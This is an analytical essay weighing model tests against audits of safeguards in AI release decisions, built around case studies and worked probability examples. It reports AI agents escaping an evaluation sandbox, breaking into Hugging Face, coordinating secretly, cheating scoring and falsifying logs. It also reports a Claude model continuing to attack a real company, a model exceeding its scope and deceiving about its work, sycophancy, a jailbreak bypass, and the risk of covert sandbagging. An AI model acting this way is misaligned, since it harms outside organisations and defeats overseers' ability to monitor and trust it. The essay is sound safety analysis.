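A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Automated tests of the model's behaviour and of skills such as maths and coding generally looked good. So did A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and usage. Some of the expert testers who try each new model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy but had no pre-launch test for it. It launched the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called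 this the wrong decision.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B tests then measured success partly by the same buttons. A model trained to please users will probably do well on a test of whether it pleased them, so the tests were likely to have the same flaw as the training.

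Manual testing partly worked as a control, because testers noticed that something was wrong. But OpenAI describes no rule for cases where testers have doubts but the scores are good. An audit of operating effectiveness would probably have found no deviation, since staff seem to have carried out every step of the review. An audit of the design might have found the missing test. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and an auditor could have compared it with the list of launch tests and seen that none covered this requirement. Both conclusions are inferences, and the second is less certain, because the auditor might have found many untested requirements and had no reason to focus on this one.

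A direct test would have been the simplest way to find the problem. Testers could, for example, show the model the same poor business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its verdicts. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. An auditor could check that commitment by listing the launches testers objected to and asking who overruled them and why.

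### Fable 5 and the narrow bypass

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline on 12 June because of a government order, not a test result. That day, the US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

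According to Anthropic, the government issued the order because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

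Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. When it released the model, Anthropic said that narrower bypasses were probably unavoidable. The Amazon report described a failure of this kind, which the company had expected and decided to accept, so the report did not contradict the test results.

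Anthropic then tested other models and found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker one, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the same models could check it. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that testers at CAISI, the US government institute, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

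Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about how serious a bypass must be before a model comes off the market, and they had no agreed rule for deciding. Anthropic argued that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would essentially halt new releases. It is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale scores a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would make the next dispute easier to settle, though the companies drafting it sell or host the models it would apply to.

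An audit of whether Fable 5's filters had run without interruption would probably not have helped here. This is again an inference, but there is no indication in Anthropic's account that a filter was switched off. More attacks on the model before launch would more likely have found the bypass, but the testers would still have had to agree that it mattered.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when their agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, as is usual in a capability test, so only isolation and monitoring were left to prevent harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report on the incident describe the following sequence of events.

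| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
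| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that a shared internal service had been taken over | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Staff did not notice the break-in | Agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led to an investigation | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and linked its agents to the break-in |

The evaluation was not meant to measure whether agents would stay inside the boundary, and its flaws seem to have contributed to the incident. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task looked for ways to cheat the scoring.

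A test of propensity would have been more relevant, and OpenAI built one after the incident. It showed that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A company that tested only the customer version could have got a reassuring result while its researchers ran the same model under far more dangerous conditions.

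OpenAI monitored models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not during these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Staff also have to act on an alert, and on 27 June they had one, correctly traced it to the evaluation, and let the run continue.

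Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own accounts differ slightly. Its blog post says that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while the technical report, published the same day, says "could have".

#### What the outside investigators could examine

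OpenAI invited two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist to investigate, and they spent six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

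The investigation was about the agents. The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well OpenAI had investigated, or whether its remedies would work. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, after the May sighting and the June alert, so the only detailed account of those missed warnings is OpenAI's own.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that the US transport accident board gets. Before the report appeared, METR itself had set out what a thorough investigation would need, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*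 lists as running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. The July investigators did interview staff, but they couldn't run the model responsible for most of the attack.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the break-in, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. They also found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small trials. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the investigators' transcripts came from a different log. An auditor who depends on time-stamped records would have to find out which logs an agent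 can alter.

#### Whether an audit would have helped

Suppose an auditor had checked whether OpenAI followed its own monitoring policy in the first half of 2026. If the policy required monitors only on certain training runs and on internal coding, the auditor would have recorded no deviation for the unmonitored cyber evaluations. An auditor who also asked whether the policy covered the right activities might have noticed the gap. This is an inference, since no such audit took place.

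An audit of how staff escalate warnings seems more promising, since the June alert left a record. But OpenAI is only now writing clearer rules on when to escalate and who can stop a run, so the auditor may have had no rule to judge the June decision against. The break-in also began just two weeks after the alert, and an auditor whose review period ended on 30 June would probably not have reported by 11 July. An outsider working inside the company might have been quick enough, if staff had told them about the alert.

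OpenAI's new rules are much easier to audit. The company now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in every training run and evaluation that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could check how long each of these responses took over a six-month period.

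### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs reviewed were involved in the incidents.

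Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. This was a failure of operation. The intended isolation was never in place on those machines, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. At OpenAI, the design was too weak for the models inside it, and agents defeated an isolation system that the company had tested and validated.

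In these incidents, models mistook real systems for part of a test and behaved worse, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model recognises a test and behaves better. When signs appeared that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but decided it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds the newest model's behaviour encouraging but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. It also describes the episode as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the open connection, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognising that its target was a real company.

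An auditor would have had a good chance of finding this problem by checking whether each machine could reach the internet. This would have taken far fewer checks than looking for harmful runs. A random sample of 300 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six harmful ones, and the auditor would have had to read about 55,000 to raise that chance to 95%. If 5% of the runs had an open connection, for example, a random sample of 59 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. The 5% is an assumption, and the auditor's good chance of finding the problem is an inference that depends on the audit covering Irregular's machines as well as Anthropic's.

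Anthropic listed measures that might have prevented the incidents, including checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the runs live and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. It also said it was talking to METR about an outside review with access to all the transcripts.

### The release that tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had also gone beyond what their task allowed, so OpenAI had recently seen that such behaviour could lead to a security breach.

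Outsiders can't tell from the reported finding how often the model overstepped, how much damage it could have done, or whether OpenAI had set a limit before it saw the result. No one can observe the consequences of a release that didn't happen, so it's unclear whether the tests prevented a serious incident or held back a model that would have caused none.

OpenAI had handled the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, differently, partially pausing it in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI added safety testing, classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and began releasing it on 3 September with its most powerful cyber abilities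 limited to a small group of trusted testers.

The decisions may have differed because the two problems are different. If the danger is that customers will misuse a model's hacking skills, the company can restrict who has access to those skills. Restricting access helps less with a model that exceeds its instructions, because the model might do so while working for a trusted customer.

A model might misbehave while OpenAI is using it internally. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of Astra and similar models. An auditor could compare when each version passed with when staff first used it, and should include versions that were never released.

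The same kind of check would suit OpenAI's decision to resume training. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. On 26 August it said that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run two days later, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Two days may well have been enough to meet the last of those requirements. Outsiders have only the company's word that they were in place before the restart, but an auditor could settle the question by reading the dated records for that one event.

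### How far these cases can be generalised

Several of these failures involved overlooked warning signs as well as inadequate testing. People at OpenAI had noticed a sign of trouble before the GPT-4o launch and before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic had held the transcripts of its earliest incident for about three months before anyone discovered the incident. More tests might have produced more warnings that people overlooked. If a company has clear rules about who must read a warning and what they must do next, auditors can help by checking whether people followed them.

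The cases can't show how often either kind of evidence fails, because there is no public count of all the releases, internal models and test runs that could have gone wrong. Three failures would be alarming among ten releases but much less so among 300. Even when a company gives a total, it may be too small to help. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. If these included the sycophantic update, OpenAI withdrew one of the five, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%.

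These cases also became public because something went wrong or a company announced a decision. Anthropic searched for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one, and it found its own within two days. Other developers may have similar incidents in transcripts they haven't searched, or may have searched and found nothing worth announcing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry.

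The comparison between tests and audits is also unfair to the tests, because it sets the recorded failures of tests that companies ran against audits that are only hypothetical. Once everyone knows what went wrong, it is easy to imagine an auditor asking the right question. Real audits can miss problems too, as when PwC's auditors had two years of Facebook's controls to examine and still reported that the controls were working.

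## Weighing both kinds of evidence in a release decision

Tests and audits both leave some chance that a release is a mistake, so the company has to decide how small that chance must be. Kaur derives a limit by comparing the loss from releasing an unsafe model with the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. Let L be the first loss divided by the second. Releasing has a lower expected loss than waiting only if the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1/L.

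If a wrong release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, release is justified only if the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%. A company that starts with even odds therefore needs evidence that cuts them a hundredfold. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one fails half as often, about 915 independent prompts without a failure are enough. If the unsafe model fails on 0.01% of prompts and the acceptable one still fails half as often, the company needs about 92,000.

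The number of prompts required depends much more on the rarity of the harm than on the exact value of L. At the 1% rate, raising L from 100 to 1,000 increases the requirement only from 915 prompts to 1,372, because every clean prompt cuts the odds by the same proportion. The requirement also depends on the starting odds. A company that initially saw a 10% chance that its model was unsafe would need only 478 prompts when L is 100, so it should write down that estimate and its reasons before it sees any results.

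The formula doesn't specify whose losses to count. Most of the losses from a delay fall on the developer, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. If L is 5 for the developer and 100 for the public, the developer would be willing to release a model with a one-in-six chance of being unsafe. Publishing L before the tests would at least let outsiders see this difference.

A company can also lower L by restricting access. Suppose that offering the model only to vetted customers would cut the harm from a wrong release to a tenth and the harm from a needless delay to half. L would fall from 100 to 20, and 595 clean prompts would be enough at the 1% rate.

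### Adding an audit to the tests

For many products, the amount of harm depends on whether a safeguard is running, which a test of the model can't establish. Suppose a developer's agents work under a live monitor that can stop a session. The developer runs a new agent through 520 independent test prompts with the monitor on and sees no harm, so the harm rate with the monitor on could still be as high as 0.57%. An auditor checks 45 random sessions from the past six months and finds that the monitor ran in all of them, so the share of sessions without it could be as high as 6.4%. Assume also that the agent does harm in 20% of sessions when the monitor is off.

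The highest plausible harm rate for the whole system is then

(93.6% × 0.57%) + (6.4% × 20%) ≈ 0.5% + 1.3% = 1.8%

The developer can lower this figure by running more tests or by paying for a larger audit.

| Test prompts, with no harm seen | Sessions audited, with no deviations | Bound on harm across all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 45 | 1.8% |
| 5,200 | 45 | 1.3% |
| 520 | 300 | 0.8% |
| 5,200 | 300 | 0.3% |

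About 70% of the original 1.8%, or about 1.3%, comes from sessions in which the monitor might have been off. The testers can't get the total below that by adding prompts as long as the audit covers only 45 sessions.

The order reverses if the agent is nearly as safe without the monitor. If its harm rate without the monitor is 2% instead of 20%, the original evidence gives a bound of 0.7%. Ten times as many prompts would lower the bound to 0.2%, while the larger audit would lower it only to 0.6%. The developer can therefore use a small test with the monitor off to decide which kind of evidence to pay for next.

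Good monitoring coverage would also make further testing the better use of effort. OpenAI says it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). If the hypothetical developer could prove the same figure, unmonitored sessions would add only 0.02 percentage points to its bound. To prove it by sampling, an auditor would have to check about 3,000 sessions and find no deviation, so it would be better to have a program compare the full records.

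#### What the total assumes

Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore at most 10%, so the total of 1.8% holds with at least 90% confidence. To reach at least 95% confidence in the total, the developer could calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence, which raises the total to 2.2%.

The calculation also assumes that the sessions without a monitor are otherwise ordinary. If the monitor tends to crash during long, ambitious sessions, and the agent does harm in half of those, the bound rises to 3.8%.

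The least certain assumption is that the monitor will run as reliably with the new agent as it did with the old ones. All 45 sessions in the audit involved earlier agents. A more capable agent might run longer sessions than the monitor can handle, or find a way to switch it off, and neither problem would appear in the old records.

### Why the results should not be multiplied

Multiplying the likelihood ratios from the test and the audit would be a mistake, even though the cost-based rule works with odds, because the test is evidence about the model and the audit is evidence about the company.

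At the 1% failure rate, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.07 and lowers an initial 50% chance that the model is unsafe to 6.8%. Suppose a careless company leaves 10% of sessions unmonitored and a careful one leaves 1%. A clean audit of 45 sessions has a likelihood ratio of 0.014 and lowers an initial 50% chance that the company is careless to 1.4%.

If either problem would make the release a mistake, and the two are unrelated, the chance of a mistake is about 8%. Multiplying the ratios instead would treat good monitoring records as proof that the model is harmless, and would give about 0.1%. An 8% chance is odds of about 1 to 11, which is low enough to release the model if L is 10, but not if it is 20 or 100. More auditing would barely help, since even a perfect audit would leave the 6.8% chance that the model is unsafe.

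### Old audits and new models

A six-month audit can easily cover several models and still miss the one the company is about to release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and shelved the successor it had planned for October. It then announced another model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, according to the list of posts on its *Safety* page. Zvi complained in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that "the release cycle has gotten too fast".

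Introducing a new model can weaken an existing control even if nobody changes the control. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, studied oversight at a generic AI developer using methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to Help Net Security, they warn that a new model behaves differently from the old one from the first day, but the monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them.

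They also describe slower changes, in which exceptions to access rules pile up and staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each removal may seem sensible, but a rule against copying the model's weights might never catch anything until someone tries to copy them. An audit that checks only coverage would miss these changes.

#### Deciding what to repeat

Periodic audits are enough for controls that change slowly, such as who can stop a training run. For each release, the company needs to rerun the tests on the new model and check again that the monitor recognises harmful sessions that model produced.

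OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This shows that the monitoring can detect what those agents did in July, but a newer model might act differently. A September incident is better evidence about newer models. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, this is only one incident, and the figures come from OpenAI itself.

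#### Letting conclusions expire

For a finding to expire automatically, as *Frontier AI auditing* recommends, the auditor has to state the conditions on which it depends. For the invented monitor, the auditor could say that the conclusion holds only while

- the monitor's version and alert rules stay the same
- sessions last no longer than the longest one in the audit
- agents can't change the monitor's settings or the logs
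- the new model is no better at evading the monitor, in a fixed test, than the models the audit covered.

The last condition lets a test of the new model cancel an audit conclusion about the old ones, without waiting for the next audit.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 could help set such conditions. It calls for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, starting with a threshold based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. An auditor could state that a finding about a monitor lapses once a new model's perplexity falls below a given value. This trigger would be crude, since a model could become better at evasion without becoming much better at predicting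 text, but nobody could dispute whether a model had reached it.

Under its EU commitments, OpenAI already reconsiders at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk. The second requirement is more useful when models come out every few weeks, provided someone is responsible for noticing the changes.

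#### Controls that depend less on the model

Some controls should carry over to a new model better than others. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping AI work across its research computers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that every research job has its own identifier, and that the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before each response. The model stops producing output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop its job. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again. OpenAI had applied this blocking rule to its frontier research and planned to extend it to the rest within days.

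An auditor could test the rule by switching Control Room off in a controlled trial and checking that the models stop. The result should hold for the next model too, as long as that model can't get around the permission check. In the combined example, a monitor that worked this way could reduce the share of unmonitored sessions, because an outage would stop the agents instead of leaving them unwatched. The auditor would still have to look for models running outside the system, which OpenAI says it does continuously. Control Room also does nothing about a problem that neither the monitor nor a person has recognised.

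### How a safety case assigns evidence to claims

The combined example has one safeguard and two sources of evidence, but a real release depends on many more. A safety case sets out how they fit together. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that companies could use safety cases to regulate themselves and that governments could use them too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case's argument to "a given context", so a case for a chatbot that only answers questions would not cover the same model once it can run code on a company's servers.

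Apollo Research's work at OpenAI shows how a safety case might divide up a broad claim, in this case that models are not covertly working against their developers. Zvi quotes the four narrower claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting the developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
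4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Evidence for the first claim has to come from training records, for the second from tests, and for the third from logs of months of real work, which an auditor could sample. But a log with no sign of subversion is weak evidence for the third claim unless the fourth is true, because a model that hid its reasoning would leave the same clean log. Writing the claims out separately shows that the third depends on the fourth, so Apollo and OpenAI know to test the fourth first.

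#### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

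The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes several guidelines that tests can show developers are following. Under these guidelines, developers should measure how often models recognise tests, set thresholds that block further work, and have partly trained models attack the isolation system to find its gaps. An auditor could use records to check other guidelines, such as those saying that developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them and that a serious alert should page the person on call and automatically pause the run.

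The approval process would also be easy to audit. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people would review each safety case, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run. The executives in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would reflect this. An auditor could list every run in a period, check that each one continued only after all the approvals were given, and ask what happened after each veto. If nobody used the veto in two years, the auditor couldn't tell from that alone whether the runs were safe or the reviewers were reluctant to use it.

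Zvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also criticizes their approach to counting incidents, and wants a company to record one as soon as a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because otherwise a model that made 50 failed escape attempts could have the same record as one that made none.

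The guidelines cover only training, not internal use or public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models and, for the risk that a model will evade oversight, some that it uses internally. A company with separate documents for each stage needs to check that together they cover every case, such as a model that has finished training and that only a few researchers use.

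OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and that it weights safeguards differently at different stages. During training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and on product controls. Auditors can therefore contribute most to decisions about training and early internal use, and tests of the model's behaviour become more important as release approaches.

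#### How confident a safety case can be

A safety case with many claims can look stronger than it is. If the conclusion depends on ten claims all being true, and the company is 95% confident in each, its confidence in the conclusion could be as low as 50%. If errors in the claims are unrelated, it is still only about 60%.

Backup safeguards reduce risk most when their failures are unrelated. If isolation and monitoring each fail in 10% of dangerous situations, and the failures are unrelated, both would fail in only 1%. But if one stolen password lets an agent disable both, the combined failure rate could be close to 10%. A reader of a safety case should therefore look hardest at any claim that two safeguards are independent. Audit records can help test that claim, for example by showing whether past outages affected both at once.

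Kaur treats how much weight to give a single test result and how to combine different kinds of evidence as separate problems, and solves only the first. Combining the evidence still depends heavily on judgement, and a single percentage at the end of a safety case would probably give a false impression of precision.

The table sets out the main claims in a release decision and what each kind of evidence can add.

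| Claim | What tests can add | What an audit can add | What neither can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't do a dangerous task | Failed attempts by a team whose methods work on a model known to have the ability | Confirmation that the team tested the version for release, with the stated effort | That the model has no ability that testers failed to look for or that it hid |
| Harm is rare with the safeguards on | An upper bound on the harm rate | Confirmation that the product has the same safeguards as the test | A bound on harms too rare for any feasible test |
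| The monitor covers every risky session | Very little | A bound on the share it missed in a past period | That a new model won't disable it |
| The monitor recognises harm | The share of planted harmful sessions it catches | Confirmation that staff repeat the experiment and fix what it misses | That it would catch a kind of harm nobody has thought of |
| Staff stop dangerous activity in time | Response times in drills | Response times for real alerts | How they would have handled a danger that raised no alert |
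| The model's aims are safe | Examples that disprove the claim, or a failure to find any | Confirmation that the company investigated warning signs | The claim itself |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Estimates of some of the risks | Confirmation that the right people approved the release | Whose costs should count, and how much |

OpenAI has acknowledged the problem described in the entry about hidden abilities. According to the AI news site Transformer, the system card for GPT-6 Astra says that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". An audit could confirm that OpenAI ran every planned test of Astra, but the results would still be misleading if the model had underperformed.

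### The objection that audits add only delay and paperwork

AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that independent audits and embedded evaluators would not have fixed what went wrong in the Hugging Face break-in. It blames OpenAI's engineering decisions, whereas the proposed remedies concern how the organisation is run and who can enter the market. The newsletter adds that large developers can afford compliance much more easily than small ones.

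The objection applies strongly to audits that check only whether paperwork exists, because a perfect record of approvals would not have made OpenAI's boundary any harder to escape. It applies less to audits in which the examiner attacks the boundary, as METR and Redwood Research did with OpenAI's monitoring. It also doesn't apply to Anthropic's open internet connection, which a simple check could have found.

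An auditor can examine the standing controls while the model is still in training, so an audit doesn't have to delay a release by its full length. The cost-based rule gives a rough test of whether the remaining delay is worthwhile. Suppose the loss from a wrong release is 100 times the loss from the delay, and the audit would catch careless operation 90% of the time. Ignoring the auditor's fee and the time needed for repairs, the audit is worth the delay if the chance of careless operation is above about 1.1%. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the chance was higher than that at the leading developers, though there are too few cases to estimate it well. For a small developer whose model could do little harm, the loss from a wrong release would be much smaller, and the audit might well be a waste of time.

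The controls themselves are often the larger expense. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also says its new safety requirements slow its releases. A company that accepts these burdens alone can lose ground to its rivals. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Audits could reduce this problem by giving each developer some assurance that the others were accepting the same burdens.

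Having no criteria at all can also cause delay. In June 2026, after the US government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the government, knew what a developer had to show to get approval. He concluded that officials would keep refusing approval until they had a standard. Fable 5 returned within weeks, but a company still can't gather the right evidence if it doesn't know what the evidence has to show.

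A standard can also be too detailed. National Law Review warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. A standard that limits the harm rate but leaves open how to meet that limit should last longer, and both auditors and testers could use it.

### The objection that tests alone should never justify a release

OpenAI has provided some of the best evidence for this view. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company restored limited access after it built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring of whole sessions, so tests alone had not been enough even for limited internal use.

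The objection is convincing for an agent of that kind. Its safety depends on monitoring and on people who respond to alerts, so a company that releases it based on test scores alone is assuming, without evidence, that both will work.

However, automated evaluations alone are sometimes enough. For a translation model whose worst likely failure is a rude sentence, L might be 5. If the odds that the model is safe were even before testing, and an unsafe version would fail on 1% of prompts, a clean result on 320 prompts would justify release, and an audit would add almost nothing.

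The decision to publish a model's weights also has to depend mostly on tests. Anyone can then run a copy without the developer's monitor, so the monitor's record over the past six months is no evidence about harm from those copies. An auditor can still confirm that the developer tested the right version and put in the effort it claimed. But if the possible harm is severe and too rare for any feasible test to rule out, even an excellent audit of the developer's controls can't replace the missing evidence, and the developer should keep the weights private.

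Holding a model back requires less evidence than releasing it. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorised scope in OpenAI's tests and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, according to the Wall Street Journal interview that Zvi quotes. OpenAI didn't need an auditor's report on its monitoring to decide against releasing the model.
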